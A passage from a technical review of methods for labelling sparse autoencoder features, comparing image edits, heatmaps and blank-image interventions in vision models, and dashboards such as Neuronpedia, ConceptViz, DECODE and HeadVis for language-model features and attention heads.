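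Heatmaps may explain part of the last gain. The judge saw heatmaps of the top images in some conditions. The published prompt for all three kinds of evidence mentions them, but the prompt for top and low-activating images does not, so the judge may not have had heatmaps in that condition. In a smaller test on NABirds, replacing coloured outlines around the active patches with a heatmap raised accuracy from 67.0 to 70.6 percent for top images, and from 70.5 to 72.1 percent for top images with edits.

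These figures are comparable only within one experiment, because the samples of features differ. Top images with heatmaps scored 66.3 percent in the main test on NABirds with DINOv3, 70.6 percent in the test of heatmaps and outlines, and 63.4 percent in a third test. The last two tests each used 200 features. Comparing the 70.6 percent with the 68.2 percent for edits in the main test would wrongly suggest that edits lower the score.

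Edits did reduce the judge's accuracy on ImageNet with DINOv3. Adding them to the top images lowered accuracy from 74.7 to 71.4 percent, a drop too large to put down to chance. When the judge also had low-activating images, adding edits lowered it from 76.9 to 76.2 percent. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's broad categories make the correct photograph easier to recognise. That explains why edits had less to add, but not why they lowered accuracy.

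Unfamiliar subjects probably aren't the cause, because Singh and colleagues trained their standard decoders on ImageNet. The SAE might be. Its average squared reconstruction error with DINOv3 was 115 on ImageNet and between 62 and 75 on the other datasets, and Gu and colleagues describe it as less well optimised. The formula excludes these errors, but a poorly trained SAE could still have less precise feature directions. SigLIP 2 gained slightly from edits on ImageNet, so the dataset alone doesn't explain the problem.

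### Pictures against words

Gu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 200 bird features in which the judge either read the one-sentence labels or saw the pictures themselves, for each kind of evidence. In every row of the table, the judge did better with the top-activating images than with a label written from them.

| Evidence | Label written from it | Pictures themselves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
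| Top images | 62.9% | 63.4% | 0.5 |
| Top + edits | 64.7% | 65.4% | 0.7 |
| Top + low | 67.3% | 69.4% | 2.1 |
| Top + low + edits | 67.1% | 72.9% | 5.8 |

Only the last difference is clearly larger than the sampling error, which is about two points for a comparison of this size. Most of that difference comes from the edits. Adding edits to the top-activating and low-activating images raised the judge's accuracy by 3.5 points when the judge saw the pictures, but labels written with the edits were no better than labels written without them.

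A picture that helps someone predict a feature's activations may not improve the label. Adding edits that show the effect of changing the feature to a summary with only top-activating images improved the labels by 1.8 points, which is less than the sampling error and less than half the gain from adding low-activating images.

Gu and colleagues suggest that a short sentence can't convey everything in the pictures. Their prompt asked for one concise sentence, so a paragraph or a list of candidate properties might have preserved more. Another possibility is that a judge who sees pictures can match them to the test photographs by overall appearance, without working out what the feature represents. The look-alike pairs limit this shortcut but don't eliminate it.

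Some features may be impossible to describe accurately in words. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that every neuron has a single correct text description, partly because some neurons respond to specific graphical patterns, so they advise against scoring a label by its similarity to a supposedly correct one. Their framework can also test a picture or any other non-verbal explanation, if there is a way to measure how well each image in a dataset matches the explanation. For a feature that represents a particular arrangement of spots, a researcher could store a pair of edited pictures with an approximate label such as "dense dark spots".

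### Does the edited picture contain more of the feature?

An edited picture is useful only if it shows the change the researcher made. Gu and colleagues checked this by passing the pictures back through the image network and the SAE, then measuring the feature's activation again. If the edit increased the feature, the new activation should be higher than it is for a reconstruction without the edit.

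For patch features, the activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4 percent of the time. The researchers also tried several strengths on each photograph, from removing the feature to multiplying it by four. The activation rose with every increase in strength in 63.1 percent of these series. This is a stricter test, yet the percentage is almost as high, which suggests that an edit usually either worked at all strengths or failed at all of them.

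The edit could fail because the last layer of the network weakens it, the decoder doesn't render it, or the result doesn't activate the same feature in the SAE. The picture could still look different in any of these cases, and a labeller couldn't tell that the difference was irrelevant.

The overall gains in the prediction test therefore average over faithful and unfaithful pictures. A researcher could measure the activation on each edited picture and discard those that moved it the wrong way, which requires only one more pass through the network. Gu and colleagues instead propose using the agreement as a signal when training future SAEs and decoders. No published work has tested either idea on labels, so it is unclear how much the unfaithful pictures reduce the benefit.

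### Features of the whole image

Features of the class token need a different procedure, because the decoder does not use that token. Gu and colleagues edit the patches that influence it instead. For a class-token feature, they calculate the gradient $g_p$, which gives the change to each patch embedding that would raise the feature's activation fastest. They then score each patch feature $k$ by how active it is and how strongly it influences the target:

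$$\sigma_k = \sum_{p} \left| z_{p,k}\,(g_p \cdot w_k) \right|$$

The method scores each patch feature by multiplying its influence by its activation and summing the products over the patches with the largest gradients. It keeps the highest-scoring patch features, often 128 or 256, and combines their decoder directions into one edit. Suppose there is only one patch. A patch feature with an influence of 0.5 and an activation of 0 would score 0, while one with an influence of 0.1 and an activation of 30 would score 3. The second feature is present in the photograph, so changing it is more likely to give a realistic result.

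A simpler method is to push the patches directly along the gradient. The next table compares the two methods on NABirds, with edits of equal size. It shows how much the class-token feature changed inside the network, and how much of that change remained after decoding the picture and passing it through the network again.

| Size of edit | Method | Change inside the network | Change after decoding |
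|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Direct gradient | 180.9 | 28.7 |
| 0.01 | 256 patch features | 50.7 | 12.6 |
| 0.03 | Direct gradient | 342.5 | −18.5 |
| 0.03 | 256 patch features | 99.8 | 33.9 |

A large effect inside the network does not guarantee a useful picture. At the larger size, the direct gradient had the greatest internal effect, but the picture it produced activated the feature less than an unedited reconstruction did. The picture had broken down, and its average squared pixel change was more than 160 times as large as with the patch features.

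The edits built from patch features were more orderly. One gradually changed a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots. Another made car headlights taller and brighter in three photographs. Across the features tested, activation moved in the intended direction 87.0 percent of the time for class-token features and 64.4 percent for patch features.

The method also shows which patch features contribute to a class-token feature. For one bird feature, the contributors included features for the object's presence, colour and shape. In all three decompositions that Gu and colleagues illustrate, the highest-scoring patch feature was an "Elsewhere" concept like the one Fel and colleagues named. Editing that feature wherever it is active alters almost the whole picture. A labeller who saw only the top contributor would learn little about what distinguishes one class-token feature from another.

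The prediction test covered only patch features. These examples show that class-token edits can be visible and consistent, but not that they lead to better labels.

### Asking a model what it sees

The blank-image method of Ferrando and colleagues avoids a picture decoder altogether, because the image network is part of a vision-language model that can describe the result in words. The researchers add the feature's decoder direction to every patch embedding at one layer:

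$$h'_p = h_p + \alpha\,w_k$$

Unlike scaling, this works when the feature is absent, because $\alpha$ does not depend on the feature's activation. The researchers chose $\alpha$ using 500 features set aside for the purpose.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* had earlier tried something similar with the model LLaVA. The researchers set one feature's activation to 100 and had LLaVA name a white image in one word. The average CLIP similarity between the word and the feature's top images was 0.259, compared with 0.212 without the intervention. Random pairs of photographs and class names scored 0.185, and correct pairs scored 0.283. The intervention therefore made LLaVA's answers more relevant to the feature, though they still matched its images less closely than correct class names match their photographs.

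Ferrando and colleagues also combined the intervention with photographs. They showed the model the feature's five top-activating images while adding the feature inside the network. The photographs supply context, and the added feature should make the relevant property stand out. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of label, measured on pictures generated from the label.

| Network and layer | Blank image | Top images, masks | Both, masks | Top images, heatmaps | Both, heatmaps |
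|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle | 0.675 | 0.723 | 0.788 | 0.791 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 3, later | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.810 | 0.857 | 0.908 |
| InternVL3, middle | 0.655 | 0.768 | 0.823 | 0.775 | 0.833 |

The blank image was worse than top images in every comparison, but combining the two was always better than either alone, with a gain of 0.03 to 0.07 over top images. For the middle layer of Gemma 3, adding the intervention to masked images helped about as much as replacing the masks with heatmaps (0.788 against 0.791).

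The combined method adds only one vector addition to the computation needed for ordinary labelling from top images. The blank-image method needs less computation than ordinary labelling because it doesn't search through a dataset. Its labels also improved steadily with the size of the language model, across versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models. Descriptions based on inputs were better at predicting what activates a feature, while descriptions based on outputs were better at predicting its effects. Combining them improved both kinds of prediction. This supports using interventions to supplement photographs, and suggests that testing only predictions of activation may understate how useful the interventions are.

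### Is the description really about the feature?

A language model asked to describe a highlighted element will probably name something, even if the intervention has no clear meaning. Ferrando and colleagues tested this with 1,000 features from Gemma 3. They replaced each feature's direction with a random one of the same length, or with the direction of another randomly chosen feature.

Labels based on the true directions had an AUROC of 0.691, compared with 0.439 for random directions and 0.448 for mismatched features, both slightly worse than guessing. Pictures generated from the true-direction labels had an average activation of 0.353, compared with 0.008 for either control. The labels therefore depend on the particular feature, not only on the prompt or the general effect of disturbing the network.

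The CLIP score separated these labels much less clearly, at 0.186 for the true directions and 0.179 for random ones. This is another sign that a meaningless label can get a respectable CLIP score.

These controls used only the blank image. The researchers did not report the effect of adding a random direction while the model views the top images. That control would show how much of the combined method's advantage comes from the feature's direction and how much, if any, comes from a disturbance that makes the model's answers more general.

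An averaged control also cannot show that each description is sound. Without any intervention, the two smaller versions of Gemma 3 correctly described the white image as blank. The largest version, which wrote the labels in the main experiment, described it as "a stylized depiction of a bird in flight". If an intervention had little effect, this model might still describe a bird, and the label could look specific and convincing.

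A sensible precaution is to record the description of the unmodified image and distrust any label that resembles it. Also starting from a black image or random noise would help if the false description changed with the starting image. Ferrando and colleagues tried such images and got similar overall results.

Researchers can also compare the labels from the two methods to find reliable ones without inspecting every feature. When the labels from the blank image and from the top images had more similar meanings, the top-image labels tended to have a higher AUROC. The features on which the methods disagree probably most need further evidence, but the disagreement doesn't show which label is right.

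### Background features labelled as animals

Disagreement was easiest to interpret for features that represent backgrounds. The count mentioned earlier covered the 300 features whose labels from the two methods differed most in IoU. Ferrando and colleagues repeated the count for a second model and for the combined method. The table shows how many features with a background label from the blank image received an animal label from the other methods.

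| Model | How images showed the active region | Top images | Top images + intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Masks | 23 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 | Heatmaps | 125 | 116 |
| InternVL3 | Masks | 19 | 13 |
| InternVL3 | Heatmaps | 125 | 117 |

The table gives counts because one published percentage is wrong. The paper lists 125 of 300 as 47.7 percent for Gemma 3, but correctly lists the same count as 41.7 percent for InternVL3.

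Adding the intervention to the top images corrected some of these labels. For the branch feature previously mistaken for a bird, the combined method gave "Flowering tree branch". With heatmaps, however, it removed only nine of the 125 animal labels for Gemma 3 and eight for InternVL3. Masks made a much larger difference than the intervention.

This makes it hard to choose between heatmaps and masks, because heatmaps gave a clearly higher AUROC for Gemma 3. A labeller could write one label from each and look for cases where only the heatmap label names an animal.

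The comparison also favours the blank-image method. Its count is zero by definition because the researchers counted only features that it had labelled as backgrounds. If it had wrongly labelled an animal feature as foliage, the error would appear in the table as a mistake by the other methods. The table would also omit any background feature that it had wrongly labelled as a bird. Manual inspection suggested that its background labels were often accurate, but the counts alone do not show this.

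### Features that show little when changed

We learn nothing from changing a feature if the change has no clear effect on the output. Kulkarni and colleagues measured how common this is with LLaVA, using the same white-image question as the earlier study. They combined their score for how well a concept matched a feature with a score for how close LLaVA's one-word answer was to that concept when they switched the feature on.

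Of 65,536 features, 12,348 (18.8 percent) were above average both at matching a concept and at producing the corresponding word. Another 13,022 (19.9 percent) were above average at matching a concept but below average at producing the word. About half the features with an above-average match therefore had a comparatively weak or different effect, although "above average" is only a relative standard.

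Joseph and colleagues measured how features affect CLIP's own classifications by setting a feature to a fixed strength on every patch and recording how the probabilities changed over thousands of possible words. In one layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features they examined had an effect concentrated enough to count as steerable. About 100 of them could shift nearly all the probability to a single concept. Others had almost no effect or changed the probabilities of hundreds of words.

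The researchers give three possible explanations for the diffuse cases. The feature may not meaningfully influence the output, it may need other features to be active with it, or the list may lack a word for what the feature represents. Only the first would justify treating the feature as unimportant. The second is a reason to edit a photograph that already contains the features that usually occur with it, as Gu and colleagues do. The third is a reason to look at a picture instead of a list of words.

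A feature can also have a concentrated effect without having a single meaning. The steerability score would be the same whether the effect fell on two unrelated words or two closely related ones, so the score alone can't identify a good label.

### When an intervention is worth the cost

Finding a feature's top images already requires measuring its activations on a dataset, so adding low-activating photographs takes almost no extra work. Editing pictures requires a decoder for the particular image network. Collecting descriptions as Ferrando and colleagues did requires the image network to be part of a vision-language model. Given the results on bird and car photographs, a labeller with limited resources should add low-activating images first.

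The photographs in that test were also a fairly weak form of the method. Gu and colleagues used the images with the lowest activations, without looking for ones that resemble the top images. Since most features are inactive on most photographs, these were probably close to a random selection. Carefully checked look-alikes might have been more informative, and the edits might then have added less, but nobody has compared such look-alikes with edits. The synthetic pairs of Meissen and colleagues do not allow that comparison either, because they combine a contrast with an edit.

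However, the test left out many of the features for which interventions may be most useful. It excluded features with more than 20 percent of their activation on the background, which Ferrando and colleagues found that labellers confused with animals. It also scored only predictions of activations on existing photographs, so it did not measure any benefit from showing what a feature does later in the network.

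Changing a feature is most clearly useful when the dataset lacks the contrast needed to interpret it. If every striped object in a collection is a zebra, the low-activating photographs will contain neither stripes nor zebras, so they cannot show which of the two the invented feature represents. Reducing the feature in a photograph of a zebra could produce a plain horse-like animal, which would favour "stripes", or remove the whole animal, which would favour "zebra". The researcher would still need to check that the activation was lower for the edited picture, and that the decoder had not just replaced an unusual animal with a more familiar one.

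## What serves as a visual summary when the feature belongs to a language model?

Researchers summarise a language model feature with a dashboard of text and other evidence, because the feature responds to text and so has no top-activating photographs or pixels to optimise. People have used dashboards to find mistakes in labels, but few studies have measured whether dashboards lead to better labels.

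### Reading a feature dashboard

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a feature has an activation on each token. Neuronpedia is a public website where people can search 50 million features and similar units. Its guide, *SAE Features*, describes the main parts of a feature's page: statistics, the text with the highest activations, the output words that the feature makes more or less likely, automatic labels, and a box for testing other text.

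One Neuronpedia page has three labels for the same feature: "terms related to plants and their characteristics", "plant species, communities, and uses", and the word "plant" or "plants". The first two describe a subject, but the third describes a word, so it also covers "plant" in the sense of a factory.

The text examples use colour to show the feature's activation on each token. A feature might represent the word "plant" or the subject of vegetation. A passage about ferns that never uses the word should activate the feature only if it represents the subject, while a passage about a car plant should activate it only if it represents the word. If all the strongest examples contain the word and concern vegetation, they fit both readings, and the researcher needs to find or write text that has only one of the two.

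Short excerpts can also leave out the cause of an activation. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a dashboard called SAEfarer with five PhD students. The students often asked to see whole documents, because words outside an excerpt can affect the activations inside it. So the activations may change when someone copies an excerpt into the test box.

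A histogram shows how many tokens activate the feature at each strength. The plant feature is active on 0.231 percent of tokens, or about one in 430. The words "plant" and "plants" are probably much rarer than that in ordinary text, which is some evidence that the feature responds to the subject of plants rather than the word. A researcher could check how rare the words are by counting them in the dashboard's dataset. But the extra activations might be very weak, and a plain histogram doesn't show what caused them.

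Bricken and colleagues added this information for a feature that responds to Arabic script by colouring the histogram according to whether each token was Arabic. Arabic made up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of those that activated the feature. The share rose from 25 percent where the feature was barely active to 98 percent where its activation was above 5. This method works because a simple program can recognise Arabic characters, whereas text about vegetation is harder to recognise.

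When no such program exists, a person can read examples from several activation ranges. Bricken and colleagues split the range from zero to the maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. They warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at the top examples. If the plant feature's strongest examples concerned vegetation and its moderate ones concerned factories, "the word 'plant'" would be the better label. Meissen and colleagues found that moderate activations also improved automatic labels for images. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) gives its automated labeller the feature's five strongest examples and five random ones from the text that activates it. The labeller also receives the ten output words that the feature promotes most and the ten it suppresses most.

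To find these words, researchers multiply the feature's decoder direction $w$ by the model's output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\ell = W_U\,w$$

Each number in $\ell$ estimates how much the feature raises or lowers one token's score as the next token in the text. The plant feature promotes "plants", the Spanish "plantas" and the German "Pflanzen". A feature for the English spelling would be unlikely to promote a German word, and "Pflanzen" does not mean factories, so these tokens suggest that the feature represents vegetation.

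Another feature, in the small language model GPT-2, seems to respond at least partly to the letters "icon". Its Neuronpedia page labels it "icons or iconic figures" and "references to icons", and neither label mentions the spelling. But the tokens it promotes include "ocl" and "ographically", which continue "icon" into "iconoclast" and "iconographically". The feature is active on only about 125 of the 3.1 million tokens behind the page, so a person could read every example.

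Promoted words are weaker evidence about features in early layers, because the multiplication leaves out everything the later layers do. They also show a feature's effect, which may differ from what activates it. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that is most active on the word "the" in mathematical text and promotes nouns such as "denominator".

Even a complete dashboard may not make the right label obvious. Bricken and colleagues found three features that respond to base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. The clue was its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Its top examples contained passages that decoded into ordinary text characters, while those of the other two features did not. The dashboard showed these examples, but someone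 had to think of decoding them to see the pattern.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows real examples beside new text written to activate the feature, to check for text that fits the label but does not activate the feature. It presents eight features that none of the new text activated, although their labels scored above 0.9 in an automated test. Three of these features may have stayed inactive because the new passages began with the words meant to activate them.

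### How people have rated features from dashboards

In a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, one author used dashboards to rate 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. Each interval could score up to 14 points: 3 for confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the promoted words fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals, meaning that the rater could not suggest what the typical neuron represented.

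The difference is large, but the ratings came from one person with a stake in the result, and they measured how well an interpretation fitted evidence that person had already seen. A separate test came closer to measuring label accuracy. Anthropic's model Claude wrote labels from activating text, then used those labels to judge whether unseen output words were among those the feature promoted. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

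Later tools have made dashboards more interactive. On Neuronpedia, people can test their own text and change a feature's activation while a model writes. SAEfarer shows which features are active when a text classifier makes mistakes. Kerrigan and colleagues collected opinions from five students who tried it. The students liked it overall, but some doubted the quality of the features. The study did not test whether they interpreted features correctly.

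### ConceptViz

Most dashboards start with a feature and help people find a concept that fits it. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, built a tool that starts with a concept and finds features for it in three stages:

1. **Identification.** The user enters a concept. The tool compares it with the automatic labels of all the features and recommends the layers with the most close matches.
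2. **Interpretation.** The user browses a map of features and opens one. A chart ranks its text examples by activation and by similarity to the label. If the label is good, the two rankings should roughly agree.
3. **Validation.** The user tests the feature on new text, then strengthens or suppresses it while the model writes.

In one demonstration, a user examined a feature that Neuronpedia labels "references to plants and plant-related topics". One example on the chart, in which "plant" meant a factory, had high activation but low similarity to the label. Li and colleagues concluded that the feature responds mainly to the word itself but associates it with vegetation.

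Next, the user had the model continue a sentence about a beautiful garden, and strengthening the feature produced more words about plants. This step was less informative because the word "plant" would nearly always mean vegetation in a garden, so both readings predict this result. A sentence about an industrial town would have been a better test.

The user study of ConceptViz had 12 computer science students, all with some experience of language model research. They spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a concept of their choice. They then rated ten statements about the tool on a five-point scale, and the averages ranged from 4.33 to 4.67. Li and colleagues do not report how many participants found a suitable feature, and they did not compare ConceptViz with another tool. The study therefore shows that the participants liked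 ConceptViz, but it does not show that the tool improved their labels. Since the search relies on existing labels, it can also miss a relevant feature whose label is wrong.

### Maps of similar features

A map showing which features are close to one another can suggest other interpretations of a feature. Researchers often make these maps with UMAP, a method that arranges points with hundreds or thousands of coordinates in two dimensions while keeping neighbours together where possible. ConceptViz maps the embeddings of the features' labels, so two features with the same wrong label will appear close together even if they respond to different things. Its map is therefore not an independent check on the labels.

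Maps made from the features' own directions avoid this problem but are still distorted. Four perpendicular directions of equal length are all the same distance apart, but no four points on a flat page can be, so a flat map must get some distances wrong. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* that UMAP can separate similar features and group dissimilar ones. Points can also overlap when a map shows thousands of them.

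The tool SAE Semantic Explorer shows a UMAP map beside a network diagram made with ball mapper, a method that covers the features with overlapping balls of a chosen radius. Each ball becomes a dot in the diagram, and a line joins two dots if their balls share a feature. Suppose four features lie along a line at 0, 0.8, 1.6 and 5, and the radius is 1. Balls centred on 0, 1.6 and 5 cover all four. The first two balls both contain the feature at 0.8, so a line joins their dots, and the third dot has no line.

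The lines represent closeness in the original space, so flattening the diagram can't create false neighbours, but the diagram changes with the radius and the choice of centres. In one case, two features about music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP distorted their closeness. In another, a dot at the boundary between food and animals contained features for sugar, honey and bees.

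Yan and colleagues give examples like these as evidence for the tool but report no user study. The tool also selects features by comparing concepts with automatic labels, so a bad label can lead it to show the wrong feature on the diagram.

### Comparing similar features side by side

A map can show that two features are close, but not how they differ. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows the text examples for similar features together. One feature in the language model Gemma 2 was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The labels seemed accurate until an expert compared the two features and saw that the boundary between them was arbitrary.

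DECODE also shows labels from three language models and highlights the phrases they agree on. Three experts each used it to sort between 85 and 106 features by hand into five categories: well-explained features, features with either of two kinds of incomplete label, features with no coherent pattern, and arbitrary splits like the one above. A classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest of the 16,384 features.

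Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features that one author had sorted with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows F1 averaged over the five categories.

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Automated scores only | 0.36 |
| One expert, with the classifier | 0.37–0.41 |
| One expert, features sorted by hand only | 0.60–0.65 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

Combining the experts helped mainly because it replaced the classifier's decisions with human ones. At least one expert had sorted every feature in the reference set by hand, so the combined result for that set did not depend on the classifier.

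The experts identified 67 to 87 percent of the features with no coherent pattern, while the automated scores identified 10 percent and classed most of the rest as well explained. This is better evidence than user ratings that people can use a display to find bad labels. But the reference set reflects one author's judgement, and the experts did not repeat the task with an ordinary dashboard. The study also tested only people's ability to judge labels, not to write them.

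The order in which experts read the evidence may matter too. One expert read the models' shared phrases before the text examples and later reversed three decisions. For one feature, the expert rejected the label after looking for the word "missing" and finding few matches, then noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" that expressed the same idea. The other two experts read the examples first and did not have this problem.

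### HeadVis and attention heads

Attention heads need a different display because they connect pairs of tokens. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, and takes most of its information from those with the highest weights. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that shows these connections when a user points at a token. The tool can also show which features at the two tokens contribute most to the weight.

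HeadVis is meant to prevent researchers from labelling a head by its behaviour on one narrow task. Earlier work had found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps to measure the width of a line by connecting line breaks. On a broad range of text, the same head also connected the two tokens of years such as 1776 and the pieces of long words, so "line width" described only one of three unrelated behaviours. The label "years from 1000 to 1999" was also too broad for the year behaviour, because in a test sentence the head responded strongly only up to 1986.

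A second head was known for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its top examples contained such a question. It seemed to find whatever content the model was about to repeat, including in dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single general behaviour, but they don't yet have a description precise enough to test.

In a third case, a head connected "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". Many heads find an earlier occurrence of the same word and copy what followed it. This one matched words by sound instead, then copied the line break.

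The last case shows why custom text is useful. One head connected places and people in ways that were hard to interpret from real text. The researchers suspected that it picked out the item that did not belong, so they wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head connected the country's name more strongly to the foreign city than to any of the others.

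Real examples were less clear. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head connected "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the unrelated word "a". An earlier head had placed information about Zambia at that word, but a display of the text alone could not show this. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight of the connection fell from 0.87 to 0.08. They consider "finds the item that does not belong" only a partial description of the head.

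The developers of HeadVis wrote these case studies and did not test whether the tool helps other researchers label heads more accurately. The public version also lacks the box for entering new sentences, which the developers used to form and test their idea about the last head.
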